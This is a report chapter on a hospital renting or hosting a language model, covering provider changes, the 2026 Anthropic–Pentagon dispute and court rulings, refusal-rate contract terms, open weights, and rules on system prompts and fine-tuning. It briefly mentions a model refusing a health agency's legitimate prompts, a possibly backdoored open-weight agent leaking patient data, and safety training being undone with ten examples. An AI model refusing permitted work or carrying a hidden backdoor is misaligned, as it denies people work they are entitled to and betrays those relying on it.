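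After every change, the hospital can run a short test before the full one. If an edit to the prompt has raised the failure rate to 1%, 300 independent questions have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure.

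## Dependence on the model's provider

When a model changes, most of a hospital's results from testing it no longer apply. If the hospital rents the model, the provider largely decides when it changes. The provider can also forbid a use, raise the price or go out of business.

### How a provider can change a deployment

New versions are the most frequent change a provider makes. The 2023 update that made GPT-4 worse at one fixed task affected customers who had changed nothing themselves. Many providers let customers choose a dated version that stays the same until the provider retires it. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025. In April it announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers, and it did so on July 14. OpenAI had said from the start that it might not keep the model in that service, so few customers probably depended on it. A hospital given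 the same three months' notice would have to choose a replacement, revise its prompt and repeat about 30,000 test questions.

Rules that rank above the hospital's own can block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The CDC needed the provider's help, so rewriting its own system prompt was presumably not enough. A single hospital could expect to wait longer for such help.

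A usage policy is a set of limits that the customer accepts by contract. It is separate from the model's trained refusals, so a model may comply with a request that the policy forbids or refuse one that it allows. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in 2026, described below, was about a usage policy.

Prices can rise with a new version. In November 2024 Anthropic charged $1 per million input tokens for Claude 3.5 Haiku, four times the price of its predecessor, and cut the price to $0.80 the next month. Customers could keep using the older model at the old price until Anthropic retired it. The price of a given level of ability has generally fallen fast, so a hospital that can switch models is more likely to gain than lose. The risk is greater for a hospital whose prompt, tests and staff training are all designed for one product.

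Providers can also fail. Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented companions, had declared bankruptcy. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. According to TechSpot, 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will keep running and user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

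The service has survived so far, but its users had no say in who will hold the records of their conversations. A hospital can reduce that risk with a contract that requires the provider to delete its staff's questions promptly. It is harder to ensure that the service keeps running. US bankruptcy law generally lets a customer keep using software it has already licensed when the supplier fails, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep a service running, and a hospital that reaches its model through an interface has no copy to keep using.

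### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

Even the US Defense Department could not get Anthropic to accept its terms. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners.

Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The district court found that these prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

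In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini came first and that officials expected Claude, ChatGPT and Grok to follow. During talks about adding Claude, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract in the department include an "any lawful use" term.

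On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused. That label lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The district court noted that this contradicted the threatened designation, because the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

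Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

Civilian agencies lost access to Claude almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked it, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a platform it runs for other agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, suspended access on March 3, but the Pentagon gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove the products. A hospital that rents a model therefore also depends on its provider's relations with the government, which it can influence even less than it can influence the provider.

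### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco set aside the designation under the older law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

Undisputed evidence before Lin showed that a deployed Claude model does not change and that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies test before approving. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was still exchanging contract drafts with Anthropic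 and wrote that "we are very close here".

The appeals court in Washington handled the challenge under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend that designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1.

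Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the 2018 law as covering manipulation by anyone, whatever the motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority answered the argument that Anthropic has no remote switch by saying that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

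The two rulings disagree about much, including retaliation, but their accounts of the technology are compatible because they concern different versions of the model. Lin's finding was about the copy already in use, which the provider can't change, while the majority's was about the versions that will replace it, which the provider controls completely. A hospital that keeps a frozen copy of a model faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because it avoids the provider's changes only as long as it accepts using an increasingly outdated model.

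On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

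### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is about authority. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would have a veto over the department, and Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. Voters can remove a president but not a company's executives.

A second argument concerns reliability during military operations. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Defense News, quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. Michael pointed to two events. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military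 operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

Anthropic defended its restriction on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It defended its restriction on surveillance by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still do serious damage. Amodei also wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

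Evidence could settle the argument about reliability. Anthropic knows how its models fail, but the department runs its own tests, and if a model passed demanding enough tests, the stated reason for the limit would no longer apply. The argument about surveillance is over whether a supplier should help with everything the law permits, which no test could settle. A company that refuses may be protecting citizens from a gap in the law or putting its own judgement above that of elected lawmakers, depending on how badly the law has fallen behind.

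The two sides are closer on the right to refuse than their language suggests. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Lin ruled against the Pentagon but wrote that it is free to choose its AI vendor. They disagree over whether a supplier may take the contract and still prohibit some lawful uses, and over what the government may do to a supplier that insists on such limits. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

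Other deployers should settle which uses are permitted before they depend on a model. The hospital should ask its provider in writing whether the usage policy allows advice on medicines, who can grant an exception, and how much notice it would get of a change.

### ChatGPT, Grok and a request for fewer refusals

On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok to GenAI.mil. Vincent reports that both are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes the intended uses as planning, logistics and paperwork, and reports that OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they don't want the portal's models used for combat. According to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, the models have safeguards that support "all lawful uses", and OpenAI does not train its public or commercial models on data from the portal.

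A department official told Vincent that the Pentagon is building its systems to avoid dependence on any one AI vendor. Having several models on one portal makes it easier to replace a supplier, which the department had just had to do. But a deployer that wants a real fallback has to test its rules on the second model before it needs to switch.

Removing contractual limits doesn't stop a model from refusing, because refusals come from its training and safeguards. In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) published documents that The Intercept obtained through a public records lawsuit. One is an updated version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, which calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Another, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an updated contract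 with the same version number.

OpenAI says that it rejected the wording, that the department agreed to remove it, and that The Intercept received an earlier draft. The Pentagon also denies that the clause was in the final contract. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that The Intercept had the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such a model, which OpenAI's account supports, but they don't establish that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

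A low refusal rate is also a poor specification by itself, because it doesn't distinguish wrongly refusing to summarise a report on explosives from rightly refusing an unlawful order. A military buyer has good reason to want fewer refusals of the first kind, as the CDC did. The buyer could specify this directly by listing requests the model must accept and requests it must still decline, and testing both.

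Some customers can negotiate over the model itself. OpenAI, for example, offers governments custom models for national security on a limited basis, but most hospitals will have to choose from the models on sale.

### What open weights solve

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model avoids most of these changes. The Claude Gov deployment falls in between, because Anthropic's model was closed but ran in an environment the company couldn't access.

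| Event | Model rented through an interface | Closed model in the customer's environment | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | May replace the old one on the provider's date | Customer tests it before installing | Customer's choice |
| Retirement | Service ends | Depends on the contract | Copy still runs |
| New usage policy | Applies under the contract, and the provider can cut off access | Applies under the contract, but is hard to enforce | Licence of the downloaded version applies |
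| Price rise | Applies on the provider's terms | Usually applies at renewal | No fee for many models, but the customer pays for hardware and staff |
| Provider's bankruptcy | Service may end or change hands | Copy may run, without new versions | Copy still runs, without new versions |
| Government ban | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The last row has become important for Chinese models, which include many of the best open-weight ones. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of them, which The Record describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs found that both startups and large firms were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

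The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The proposals come from one party's committee leaders and are not law. If they were adopted, a hospital that treats veterans under a federal contract could have to replace a model that works well, even though no provider could have taken it away.

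The risk depends on how a company uses the model. A model on a closed network can't send patients' data to its developer, but an agent with internet access could if it had a backdoor. This applies to any open-weight model with secret training data, wherever it comes from.

The warning about removal applies to closed models too. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude. A hospital can shorten the process by keeping its prompt, test questions and code check separate from any one model, so it can try them on a replacement.

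### How governments treat system prompts

Regulators have begun to ask for system prompts because officials can read them. Neumann and colleagues searched for policy documents that directly address system prompts and found only eight, from countries including Australia, Britain and Singapore. They examined the American and European approaches in detail.

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Truthfulness includes acknowledging uncertainty. A vendor can show that its model is neutral by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or evaluation results.

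Guidance from the White House budget office followed in December 2025. It requires agencies to obtain documents that describe the model, system or data, and allows them to ask for more. The guidance mentions system prompts in connection with the model's training, an institution's own controls and changes by third parties, but not in the part on evaluating models. Neumann and colleagues infer that its drafters assumed an official can judge a prompt by reading it.

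The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Providers that follow it are expected to write a specification for their most advanced models, covering the model's principles, their order of priority, the topics the model should refuse and its system prompt. Evaluators receive this document, so they can compare the model's behavior with what the provider intended. But the Code doesn't require a history of changes to the prompt or a new evaluation when the prompt changes, and it doesn't cover prompts that deployers add.

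The hospital could satisfy a disclosure rule by publishing the one sentence in its prompt about children's doses, but that sentence wouldn't show whether the assistant states a dose in response to 2% of questions about children or to none of them.

### Contradictory claims and a false sense of control

Neumann and colleagues also asked whether research justifies this confidence in prompts. They selected 287 papers, published between 2022 and 2025, from 923 records and extracted each paper's claims about what system prompts can or can't do. They sorted the claims under eight goals, six of which concern the system's behaviour, and found both support and criticism for every goal.

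| Goal | Claims in favour | Claims against |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with stated values | Naming the values reduces unsafe replies | Models follow familiar values better than a user's own |
| Accessibility | Anyone can change the model's behaviour by editing text | Users can't predict what an edit will do |
| Adaptability | A role or policy fits the model to a new field | Models enforce some rules and forget others |
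| Performance | Specific prompts make answers more accurate | Some studies find no measurable effect |
| Stability | Ranking instructions keeps behaviour consistent | Some models follow lower-ranking instructions more reliably |
| Security | Defensive prompts block many attacks | Attackers can extract prompts or use their own to unlock a model |

The other two goals concern how to write and maintain the prompt and how to audit it. Researchers disagree even on whether a long, specific prompt works better than a short one.

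Many of these contradictions may be only apparent. Tests of the instruction hierarchy have shown that a prompt can work on one model and fail on another, so two opposite findings can both be correct. The review sorts claims without rerunning the experiments, and its coverage ends in 2025, before much of the recent training that makes models follow their prompts more reliably, so it can't be used to estimate how often a current model will follow the hospital's prompt.

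Neumann and colleagues' central warning is that officials who regulate the text of a prompt may believe they have dealt with a risk when they have only dealt with a description of it. People read a rule with an understanding of obligation and purpose, while a model turns the same words into probabilities shaped by its training. An institution can therefore comply with rules about prompts without changing what its model does.

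Neumann and colleagues also expect institutions to overuse prompts because they are easy to write. A hospital that has successfully set its assistant's tone with one sentence may add others for doses, privacy and consent without asking whether each rule works. Responsibility also becomes unclear when the provider, a software supplier and the hospital each add instructions that the others can't see. If the assistant then states a dose, perhaps none of the three has the full instructions that produced it.

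They propose pairing every written requirement with a test, setting the pass mark before release and keeping a record of every change. They doubt that better models will make this unnecessary. A model that followed its prompt almost perfectly would weaken their case in practice, but the hospital would still need a test to know that the model was that reliable.

Neumann and colleagues warn that governments could also use procurement to make providers remove or weaken safety rules written into prompts. The Pentagon's request for fewer refusals resembles this, although the published documents don't show whether OpenAI would have met it through a prompt or training.

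### When fine-tuning makes a deployer a provider

European law places more duties on providers than on deployers, so a hospital that alters a model needs to know whether it has become a provider. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give a rough test, under which an organisation becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

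The hospital would be nowhere near that. One pass over its 400,000 tokens of training conversations with the 70-billion-weight Apertus model would take about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁵) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

Training that model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is more than 12 million times the hospital's total. To exceed that threshold, the hospital would have to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens. If a deployer can't find or estimate the computation used to train the original, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, still about 200,000 times what the hospital would use.

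The test is easy to apply, but it measures the effort put into a modification rather than its effect on the model. Qi and colleagues undid much of a model's safety training with ten examples, which would count for almost nothing under this test. If an organisation does exceed the threshold, the guidelines limit its duties to its own modification, so it needn't document the whole original model.

A separate rule in Article 25 of the AI Act applies when an organisation changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The organisation then takes on the duties of the system's provider, even if it hasn't trained anything. A hospital could come under this rule by writing a system prompt that turns a general chatbot into a tool for treatment decisions. Fine-tuning the same chatbot to write politer letters would not bring a hospital under the rule. The Act's main duties for high-risk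 systems begin to apply in December 2027.

### Medical devices that change

Medical-device law has a longer history with products that change after approval. Whether the hospital's assistant counts as a device depends on its purpose and the country. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

For software that counts as a medical device, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration. Since 2022, federal law has let manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance and then make those changes without a new submission, as long as they follow the plan. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the specific changes, explain how each one will be developed and tested, and assess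 its benefits and risks. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems that continue to learn don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and assessors reviewed at the start.

These plans suit a manufacturer that controls its own model. It can state, for example, that it will retrain on new prescriptions each year and release the result only if the rate of forbidden doses stays below 1 in 10,000. A company that builds its device on a rented model can't describe the next version this way, because the provider will train it and may disclose little about how. The company could ask the provider to keep the approved version available for a fixed number of years, or use an open-weight model and decide for itself when to change it. Otherwise, the provider could retire the approved version before regulators had cleared its replacement.
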